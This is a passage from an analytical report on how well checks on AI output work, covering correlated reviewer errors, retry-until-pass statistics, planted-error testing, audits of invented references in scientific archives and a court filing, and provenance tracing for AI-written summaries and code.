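At the correlations they measured in real models, a team would pay for ten verdicts and get little more than the accuracy of one.

Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. A latent class model estimates a reviewer's error rates statistically from repeated verdicts, without knowing the right answers. The usual version assumes that the verdicts are independent, so ten identical verdicts on an item count as evidence that the reviewer is very reliable. This version underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and problem set, by a median of 0.31.

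A version that allows for correlation did much better. On the easier problems, its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value about 90% of the time. But those intervals were on average more than 50 percentage points wide, so one can learn little about a reviewer by asking it the same thing again.

Known answers help more. When Zhang and Martinez supplied the human labels for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 percentage points to under 3, at least where the reviewer was better than chance. The way they chose the labelled items made accurate estimation look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The labels didn't improve the verdicts on individual items, so they help a team estimate a batch's defect rate but not decide which outputs to hold back.

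One of the three prompts left out the reference answer, which reviewers at a checkpoint usually lack. With that prompt, all seven models accepted wrong answers to the harder problems at least as often as right ones, which makes d − a zero or negative in the correction formula. A pass from such a reviewer is no evidence that an answer is right, and may be evidence that it is wrong. Repeating the review ten times only makes the result look more reliable.

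The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably better reviewers. Their verdicts may not be less correlated, though, because the study found no clear relation between correlation and model size. Adding a different model can provide more information than running the same model again, depending on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

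### Retrying until a pass

Teams also repeat the generation step, having the AI system produce new outputs until one passes the check. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects reliability.

Let t be the probability that the check rejects an attempt, and w the probability that an attempt is defective and passes anyway. Among the attempts that pass, the share that are defective is

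w / (1 − t)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If each attempt is a fresh draw from the same system and the check stays the same, the output that finally passes is no better or worse than one that passed the first time. But more attempts make it more likely that something passes. With up to n attempts, the probability of ending with a defective output that passed is

(1 − tⁿ) × w / (1 − t)

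If the system gets a task right half the time and the check is the same as before, the probability that an attempt is sound and passes is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the probability that it is defective and passes is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The remaining 0.425 is the probability that the check rejects the attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | A sound output passes | A defective output passes | Defective share of passes |
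| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 76.3% | 16.1% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 82.6% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Retrying produces more answers, and most of the additional ones are sound. In the table, going from one attempt to ten adds 35 sound outputs and 7 defective ones per 100 tasks. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how a wrong answer compares with no answer. A team that would rather have no answer than a wrong one may prefer to stop early and pass the task to a person.

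The defective share stays constant at 17.4% for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retrying makes the accepted outputs worse on average. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts sound, and half are hard, with 10% sound. On the first attempt, 17.4% of all accepted outputs are still defective. But most of the easy tasks pass at once, so the retries go mainly to the hard ones, where about 65% of accepted outputs are defective. With up to ten attempts per task, the defective share of all accepted outputs rises to about 33%.

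The number of attempts is therefore worth recording, because a user who sees only "passed" can't tell whether an output passed on the first attempt or the fifth. In this example, an output that first passes on the fifth attempt almost certainly belongs to a hard task and has roughly a 65% chance of being defective, compared with 17% for one that passes on the first attempt.

The formulas also don't cover a system that sees why the check rejected an attempt and revises its work, as in the earlier example of 100 AI-written programs.

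Missed errors matter more when a task has many steps and each accepted result feeds into the next. Liu and colleagues show that, if the system can't repair an accepted error later, all 100 steps of a task have a 95% chance of being right only if fewer than about one accepted result in 2,000 is wrong. Extra attempts keep the process from getting stuck, but they can't make up for a check that lets through more errors than that. They derived this mathematically, and their experiments, on pairs of maths problems and on arithmetic, don't test it directly.

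### Measuring a checkpoint with planted errors

A team can measure its own checkpoint the way Shen and colleagues measured their radiologists. It plants known errors in some of the outputs it has verified as sound, mixes all the verified outputs into the normal flow of work, and counts how many of the errors reviewers flag. How often reviewers flag the outputs without planted errors gives the false alarm rate. All the outputs need careful checking first, because a real error that the team overlooked would count against a reviewer who found it. Three readers checked the radiology reports for this reason.

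A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could reasonably be from 67% to 89%. If they caught 160 real defects in a batch, they would have missed between 20 and 79 others. Shen and colleagues' results show the same imprecision. With the same instructions, DeepSeek-R1 found 51% of the full set of 127 errors and 61% of the 64 in the smaller test.

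A larger problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. An unrelated word in the middle of a sentence is easier to spot than a plausible but wrong dose. CORA's mistakes fell on questions that physicians also found hard, which suggests that reviewers will tend to catch a larger share of randomly planted errors than of real ones. People also plant the errors they can think of, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch other kinds. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61% to 84% after it was given examples of the same categories of error, and there is no reason to expect a similar gain on errors outside them.

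Real errors make better test material if a team has kept them. Shen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed quality control, and it found 95% of the 60 errors in them. But a hospital's own review had already caught these errors, so they were probably easier to find than the ones it missed. The most informative examples are errors that past reviews missed, such as an invented reference that a reader reported after publication.

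A team can't work out the detection rate in everyday work just by counting correct flags. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 117 errors in 800 real reports, and 56.5% of its flags were right. A hospital could use these figures to estimate how much time it would spend on false alarms, but to calculate the detection rate it would also need to know how many errors the model missed.

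Planting errors to measure how often reviewers miss them can change how carefully they review. If 2% of outputs are defective and the team plants errors in another 10%, reviewers meet errors six times as often as usual and may stay more alert. They may also read more carefully if they know that a test is under way. Planting errors at a low, steady rate, perhaps one in every few hundred outputs, affects reviewers' behavior less but takes longer to produce a usable figure.

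The team must also keep a list of the errors it planted and remove every one before release, including those the reviewers missed, so that the test doesn't add errors to the released work.

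## Several checks in a row

Since one reviewer can easily miss a fifth of the errors, teams often add a second check and expect it to catch most of what the first one missed. The second check will catch fewer of these if both checks tend to miss the same errors.

### Two checks that each miss 20%

Suppose two reviewers each inspect every item in a lot, and each misses 20% of the defects. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the defects that got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% escape both. More generally, the share that escapes both is

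m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many escapes.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that escape both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
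| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Reviewers may tend to miss the same defects even if they don't influence each other. Suppose a third of the defects are hard to spot, and each reviewer independently misses 60% of those but none of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all defects, and 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 12% get past two reviewers. A third such reviewer would bring that down to 7.2%. If each reviewer instead had a 20% chance of missing any defect, independently of the others, three reviewers would let through only 0.8%.

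Correlated misses are also hard to notice. A common way to estimate the total number of errors, borrowed from counting wild animals, is to multiply the numbers that two reviewers found and divide by the number that both found. Suppose there are 100 errors and each reviewer finds 80. If their misses are independent, both find 64 of the same errors, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the right total of 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both find 72 of the same errors, and the estimate drops to about 89. Together they found 88, so the team would think one error was left when there are 12. Planted errors can reveal the overlap, because the team knows how many it planted.

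### Invented references in four archives

Scientific publishing has several checks in a row. Authors are supposed to read what they cite, archives screen the preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) they host, and journals send submissions to editors and reviewers. Counting invented references is a good way to measure what gets through, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles and from which they took a 10% sample. They looked for titles that don't exist:

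1. They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Allowing for small differences in wording, 95.1% of the references matched.
2. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, went through the rest and removed those that were probably not academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
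4. They looked those up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if a record clearly matched, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Some of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked or the software had misread. Such failures also happened before people wrote papers with AI, and the rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. This method estimates how many references in a whole archive are invented without determining whether any particular one is real.

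| Archive | Main fields | References checked | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

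The figure for PubMed Central must have been scaled up to the full archive, because the sample averages only about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is under 800. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this estimate. AI is still probably the main cause, because the excess was larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing and in individual papers with more such signs. Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound because they used lenient matching and compared only titles.

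The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Checking only a few references in a paper will therefore usually miss the invented ones.

### What moderation and peer review stopped

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These contained invented references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted manuscripts, but the moderators accepted far more manuscripts than they rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. To study journals, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented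 references.

The share of invented references that get past both checks is unknown. Multiplying the two rates gives 67%, but that is only valid if the second rate applies to whatever got past the first check, and nobody followed the arXiv papers into journals. The first rate comes from arXiv papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and the second from biology papers that had already passed bioRxiv's own screening.

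The second rate also leaves out preprints that journals turned down. If journals reject papers with invented references more often than other papers, as arXiv's moderators do, they stop more of these references than 85.3% suggests. But authors can still submit a manuscript to a journal after arXiv rejects it, so the invented references that moderators stopped may be published anyway.

arXiv moderation isn't designed to audit reference lists, and peer reviewers don't routinely look up every source, so neither rate shows how often a dedicated reference check would miss invented references. Moderators mostly stopped invented references by rejecting manuscripts that also had other problems. The rates are a good guide to what happens when people at each stage leave the checking to someone else, as Deloitte's client did.

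The tenth of journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer invented references, and the lowest tenth had markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a second large audit, *Fabricated citations*, in The Lancet in May 2026. It covers 2.5 million articles that PubMed Central added to its open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

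CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how this audit judged references one at a time. Many references carry an identifier, a number that points to a record in PubMed, the main index of medical articles. The software compared the details in each of these references with its PubMed record. It filtered out likely false alarms, then searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of the four counted as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, the mismatch counted as an ordinary reference error.

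One paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the software checked were invented. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers.

The system's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of its flags were right, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are false alarms and about 3,700 are invented. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure the system's recall, the share of invented references it detects (Practical Neurology, *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, 2026). If it detected 80% of them, the true total would be about 4,600, and if it detected 10%, about 37,000.

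### Why the two totals differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The three other archives Zhao and colleagues studied can't explain the gap, because it exists within PubMed Central. In the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 references checked per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

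The main reason is probably that the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier. It excluded the remaining 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached another article's number. Most invented references were therefore probably excluded. They would need to make up only about 1.2% of the excluded group to account for the whole 0.27%.

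The two methods also make opposite errors. Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases, so they missed many invented references but can name the ones they found. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the baseline, which captures more of the problem but could include some real works. Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the true scale, but an editor deciding about a particular paper needs evidence that identifies individual references, as Topaz and colleagues' does.

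Some publishers have begun to check references directly. Taylor & Francis says it sends articles back to their authors if the references are suspect, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The ban gives authors a reason to check, but moderators still have to find the invented sources before they can impose it.

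### A court filing and the opposing lawyers

Unlike most papers and reports, court filings are checked by an opponent who gains by finding mistakes. On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court case about the Prince Group's assets. The motion misquoted some legal authorities and cited others that AI had made up.

The firm had training and policies to guard against this, but neither is a checkpoint, because neither can hold back a document. Before lawyers can use the firm's AI tools, they must complete a course that teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The firm also pointed to its comprehensive AI policies in its letter of apology to the judge, as Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated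 material in court filing* reports.

Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, which represents the Prince Group, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its other filings in the case. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm found no more errors that it attributed to AI, but it did find some clerical errors that it had also missed the first time.

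The opposing lawyers probably did better because they had no reason to trust the motion and a strong reason to look up what it cited. A colleague who reviews a draft under the same deadline and knows the author has had the training is more likely to assume the citations are fine. But opponents see a filing only after it reaches the court, so a firm that wants this kind of scrutiny before filing has to ask someone inside to check the draft as an opponent would.

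### Models that make the same mistakes

A team might instead have a second AI model check the first one's work. Running the same model again adds little, because it tends to repeat its errors. The evidence suggests that even a model from another company often makes the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

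Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes a model a lenient judge of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

*Correlated Errors* used models that are now old, but later work also found correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better, on examples where people had already decided the right answer. The errors of ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. By the design-effect formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

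GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the models' average of 92%. On a set of safety questions, the vote scored 68%, below the models' average of 71%.

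Some of these shared errors may be errors in the test. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models' answers will all differ from it. Hossain and colleagues added wrong labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they did this with the ten weaker judges. A model that is right 92% of the time makes few errors, so bad labels could account for a larger share of them.

Weaker models shared few errors with the strong ones. Adding five small models to six strong ones (the three above and three Gemini models) doubled the group's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety questions, this mixed group's majority vote scored highest, at 71.3%. On the other set it scored 91.5%, below the three strong models on their own, because the added votes were more independent but also more often wrong.

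A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. The best one got 90.5% right and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### When agreement is informative

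Agreement is good evidence when wrong answers rarely coincide. Let R be the probability that two models are both right, W the probability that both are wrong, and c the chance that two wrong answers are the same. If the models agree, the probability that they are right is

R / (R + W × c)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are right (R) is 0.64 and the probability that both are wrong (W) is 0.04. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, R rises to 0.72 and W rises to 0.12.

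| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | Agreed answer is right, independent errors | Agreed answer is right, correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, as with yes-or-no questions | 94% | 86% |
| 60%, as on Kim and colleagues' four-option questions | 96% | 91% |
| 1%, as might happen with open questions | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Correlated errors are most harmful when the models only judge whether an output passes, because two models that are wrong about the same item always give the same verdict. If each model has to produce its own answer instead, two models can both get a hard question wrong but give different answers, and the disagreement reveals the error.

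Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve problems separately. All four never gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition maths problems, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14.3% of a broad set of ten-option questions. The science questions have only four options, so the number of possible wrong answers doesn't alone determine how often the models make the same mistake. Whether one wrong answer is especially attractive matters more.

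References are a favourable case for comparing models, because there are so many titles a model could invent that two models are unlikely to invent the same one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for literature in four fields and looked up the 69,557 citations they gave. A real publication matched 16.5% of the titles cited by only one model, 87.4% of those cited by two, and 95.6% of those cited by three or more.

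The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% makes the method look better than it is. The 16.5% is the rate among titles that only one model gave, not the overall accuracy of a single model. Across all ten models, about 58% of citations matched a real work, which is a fairer starting point. When a model garbles a real paper's title, the result rarely matches any database or any other model's version, so it adds to the failures in the one-model group. Naser tested small and mid-sized models without search tools, and models that look up their sources should invent fewer.

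Repetition helped here even with a single model. Citations that appeared in at least two of three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once, because a model that generates references from scratch tends to invent a different one each time. Repetition helps less when a model judges a finished answer. Asking for ten verdicts is hardly better than asking for one, since the model is likely to misread the answer in the same way again.

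Requiring agreement also discards real works that only one model identified, and agreement shows only that a work exists. For a finished reference list, looking up each entry is usually cheaper and more reliable than asking three more models.

If a check has no such record to consult, it helps to give the second reviewer new information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which eight AI answers, apparently from the same model, all agreed. On three question sets, 13.4–22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents containing arguments against its answer reversed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

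Those reversals are too unreliable to use as corrections. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents reverse 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. That reverses 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, so accepting every reversal would introduce more errors than it fixed. But nearly half of the 64 reversed answers were wrong, compared with 15% of the whole set, so a person with limited time should check the reversed answers first.

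### Invented references in the databases

Looking up a reference can expose it as invented only if the database has no entry for it. Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference in a published journal article can get its own entry. Someone who later searches for the title will find that entry and may conclude that the work exists.

Zhao and colleagues counted references that they couldn't link to any real publication but that already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. They found that the number of these references has grown steeply since 2024, with increases in all four archives.

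This makes checks miss the same errors even when the people running them never communicate. If an author, a reviewer and an editor all search Google Scholar, the same false entry can mislead all three. The audits can miss invented references for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would count as real. Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only if it appeared in none of their four databases, which included Google Scholar, so a false entry there would keep an invented reference from being counted.

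Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the invented works his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. Zhao and colleagues add that developers train AI models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn these references. Several models could then give the same invented title, so their agreement would no longer be good evidence that a work exists.

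For now, a checker can avoid most of this by finding the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it, and ignoring entries that consist only of citations. That takes longer than a search, and some older works have no page online.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

Even a perfect lookup can't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem". Neither gives a rate, and part of the difficulty is that there is no easy way to measure one.

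A program can find an invented reference in seconds by searching for its title. No database records what each article can properly support, so someone has to get the work, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim to check whether a real reference supports it. The passage may support only a weaker claim, or the same claim about a different group of patients, and two experts may disagree about whether that is good enough.

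A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim also passes all the quick checks. The link opens, the identifier is correct and the title matches, so running all three checks catches no more of these errors than running one. The checks may even make things worse if a reviewer sees that the references have passed and assumes somebody has read them.

Better AI tools and stricter lookups will probably shift errors from invented sources to real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. A model with a search tool is less likely to invent a source, but it can still miscite a real one. An author whose invented reference fails a lookup can replace it with a real work on roughly the same subject without reading it. Rudge suspected something similar in the corrected Deloitte report.

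A second check is therefore most useful if it does something the first one can't. A program can look up every reference, so the human reviewer can read the sources behind the claims that the conclusion depends on. If a report has 60 references and its main recommendation relies on four, reading those four carefully will usually protect the user better than looking up all 60 again.

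## Tracing an error to its source and to the products that used it

When someone discovers an error that got past every check, the people responsible have to find out what caused it and who has already used it. They usually trace the error back to its source, such as a model version or a misread instruction, and then trace forward from that source to every product that used its output. For example, if a reader reports an invented reference, the firm traces it back to the run of the AI tool that produced it, then forward to every other report with citations from that run.

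### What to record

A provenance record lists the system, version, input and person that produced an output. It needs at least six entries for tracing.

| Entry | What it allows after someone finds an error |
| --- | --- |
| Model and version | Finding everything that a faulty version produced |
| Prompt | Finding outputs that depend on the same badly worded or misread instruction |
| Sources | Finding outputs based on a document that was wrong, and telling the model's mistakes from the document's |
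| Editor | Asking the person who changed or approved the passage |
| Lot | Holding or withdrawing everything made under the same conditions |
| Recipients | Warning the people who have the output |

The record also has to be matched to the right output. A simple way is to store a copy of the output with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. The copy is necessary because rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the error. Models often give a different answer each time, and the provider may have retired the version that made the error.

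The list of recipients is the hardest part of the record to keep complete, because recipients pass the output on. EU food law handles this by requiring each business to record its direct suppliers and direct business customers, so that investigators can trace a product one step at a time. This works only if every organisation in the chain keeps a record. If 80% of organisations do, independently of one another, an investigator can trace an output through three handovers about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

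### A faulty model version

Suppose a company has used AI to write 10,000 summaries of medicine leaflets and sent them to 200 pharmacies. It then discovers that one model version misreads decimal commas, so 2,5 mg sometimes becomes 25 mg. That version wrote 1,200 of the summaries, and 60 of those 1,200 contain a wrong dose. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the other summaries are correct. Reviewing one summary takes six minutes, and the reviewers catch 80% of the wrong doses and wrongly flag 5% of the correct summaries.

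| | Version on record | No version on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries to review | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Review time | 120 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Wrong doses caught | 48 | 48 |
| False alarms | 57 | 497 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 9% |

Without the version, the company takes over eight times as long to catch the same 48 errors, and then has to sort them from nearly 500 false alarms. In practice the reviewers would probably catch fewer, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

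Other entries can narrow the search further. If the record includes the source leaflets, a program can pick out those that contain a decimal comma. If 300 of the 1,200 do, the review takes 30 hours.

Gaps in the record widen the search again. If 500 more summaries have no version entry, the company has to treat them all as suspect. A wrong entry is worse than a missing one because it takes a suspect summary off the list, so nobody checks it.

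The company can then use the list of recipients to warn the pharmacies that received the affected summaries. Without the list, it has to warn all 200, including many with nothing to correct, and pharmacists who get several such warnings may stop reading them.

### Authorship recorded as people write

Google has a much more detailed record for its code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare AI-written and human-written code from April 2025 to April 2026. The record covers 3.52 million code changes in all programming languages. Over the year, the AI-written share of code with known authorship rose from 29% to 69%.

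Google's tools log the source of each byte (roughly, each character) as the programmer works. The source may be the keyboard, an automatic completion or an AI agent that edits files. The researchers grouped all the AI features together and carried the source labels over to the final code that the programmer submitted.

Much of that code has mixed authorship, so they gave each line an AI share rather than a single author. The share is the fraction of the line's labelled bytes that came from AI. If an AI tool wrote 30 of a line's 40 bytes, a fault on that line counts as 0.75 of an AI fault and 0.25 of a human one. When a fault spans several lines, it gets their average share, weighted by length.

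Tran and colleagues looked for faults only in C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. They used static analysis, in which a program warns about suspicious patterns in code without running it, on 10.46 million lines of submitted code. The warnings therefore show patterns that remained after human review.

| Kind of warning | AI rate divided by human rate |
| --- | --- |
| Outdated functions | 1.41 |
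| Needless copying and memory use | 1.39 |
| Numeric and conversion errors | 1.25 |
| Poorly organised links between files | 1.15 |
| Misused or invalid function calls | 0.93 |
| Use of data at the wrong point in its lifetime | 0.71 |

Two categories, needless copying and poorly organised links between files, make up 82% of the gap in the categories where AI-written code did worse. Nearly all the warnings about links concern header files, which tell one part of a program what another part contains. For correctness and safety as a whole, AI-written code had slightly fewer warnings than human-written code, with a ratio of 0.94.

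AI-written code also used about twice as many loops and relied less on the standard library, a collection of ready-made, well-optimised functions. It is unclear how much less, because the difference is 30–40% in the paper's text, but the ratio of 0.4 in its table would mean 60%.

Programmers may also use AI for different work than they do by hand. The typical AI-written change was larger (89 lines, compared with 33) and contained more new code. New code needs new links to header files, so some of the excess in that category may come from the kind of work rather than the use of AI.

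Reviewers left 1.39 times as many comments on AI-written changes as on human-written ones, and raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting. These figures aren't adjusted for size, though, and a change with more lines gives reviewers more to comment on. AI-written changes also failed to build about 1.3 times as often, but programmers undid them after submission at about 0.9 times the human rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that existing checks stop most of the serious breakages and that the remaining burden is upkeep and computing. The evidence fits that conclusion, but programmers would also undo few changes if nobody noticed the remaining faults.

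Tran and colleagues expected quick reviews or tired reviewers to let more inefficient code through, but found no clear relation between whether it got through and either the length of the review or the number of rounds.

### The rise in computing use

The "5-8% increase in compute resource consumption" in the paper's summary comes from comparing two groups of functions, the small units that make up a program. AI wrote most of one group and people wrote most of the other. The figure does not measure a rise in Google's total computing. The researchers matched about 6,000 functions in each group by how much programmers had edited them, and tracked their share of each application's computing over the year.

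Processor use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level in the AI group and 1.25 times in the human group, a difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times its starting level in the AI group and 1.25 times in the human group, a difference of about 8%. Most of the growth in the AI group therefore also occurred in the human group.

The extra copying and loops could plausibly have caused the difference, but the study can't establish that they did. Teams may turn to AI for functions they are expanding, which would need more computing no matter who wrote them. Matching by the amount of editing only partly solves this problem. Tran and colleagues write that the result "confirms" the effect of the inefficient patterns, but acknowledge elsewhere that their controls don't make it a causal estimate.

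The researchers also couldn't use these data to trace a fault to an individual model, only to "AI", so the data wouldn't support the search in the medicine example. Google used a changing mix of models during the year, and the identities of individual models were masked or merged before the researchers received the data. If one early version produced most of the needless copies, this study couldn't have shown it.

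### Feeding the findings back

Tracing errors to their source also helps prevent new ones, because a team that knows which faults a source tends to produce can give it better instructions. Tran and colleagues tested this on 50 functions that each had at least one of the efficiency warnings. They removed the body of each function and asked an AI coding agent to rewrite it, first with a plain prompt, then with general advice on efficiency, and finally with advice on the specific faults they had found. They ran each prompt three times per function, producing 450 new versions.

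The average number of targeted warnings was 1.28 in the original functions and 1.26 with the plain prompt. It fell to 1.22 with general advice and 1.12 with specific advice, 11.1% below the plain prompt. Specific advice worked better than general advice but left most of the warnings in place. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 50 functions and the averages are given without a margin of error.

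They also scored how efficiently each new version ran, giving it 1 if it was better than the original, 0.5 if about equal and 0 if worse. The average rose from 0.294 to 0.385, which the paper reports as a 31% improvement. But an average below 0.5 means that even with the best advice, the agent made efficiency worse more often than it improved it.

### AI-written code in public projects

Few organisations keep records like Google's. In public software projects, the best available evidence of AI authorship is often a signature the tool leaves in the project's history, such as its name as co-author of a change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched for these signatures on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They collected 302,579 commits, or saved changes, by five AI assistants in 6,299 projects.

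They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366. Nearly nine in ten of these issues were style or maintenance problems, such as unused variables.

The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. They matched it by the type of warning and the surrounding code, because line numbers shift as people edit a file. Of the 464,900 issues they could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. One issue that disappeared was in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. The AI assistant Devin had used a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

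Older issues were about as likely to survive as recent ones, with 22.8% of issues more than nine months old still present, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. This may mean that developers either fix an issue soon or leave it alone, but the older issues also came from earlier tools and different projects.

The 22.7% is uncertain despite the large numbers behind it. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand. Their reported accuracy figures imply that the software recognised 39 of the 48 issues that had survived, a detection rate of 81%, and wrongly counted 6 of the 51 that were gone as surviving, a false alarm rate of 12%. The formula for recovering a true defect rate then puts the share surviving at (0.227 − 0.118) / (0.812 − 0.118), or about 16%. Because the false alarm rate is based on only 51 issues, it could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 23%, so the true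 share could be as high as reported or close to zero.

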